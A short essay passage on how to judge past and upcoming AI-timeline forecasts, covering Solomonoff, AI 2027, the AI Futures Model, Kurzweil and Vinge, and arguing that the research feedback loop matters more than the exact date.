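Some forecasts were partly right. Solomonoff's trend in hardware prices held up much better than his prediction of when capable software would arrive. When a forecast combines several claims, each one needs to be assessed separately.

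Forecasters also sometimes underestimate progress. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, but the AI Futures Model later gave a very low probability to the acceleration that its developers now infer. Recent errors in both directions are a reason to widen the range of forecast dates, but not necessarily to move it later.

The next important forecast dates are close: 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, 2029 for Kurzweil's human-level machine and 2030 for the end of Vinge's range. Each forecast could be right about the date but wrong about the mechanism, or the reverse. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 but progress hardly sped up afterwards, the forecasters would have been wrong about the feedback loop. The feedback loop matters more than the date, so they would have been right about the more important part if the researcher arrived in 2032 and a decade of progress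 followed within a year.
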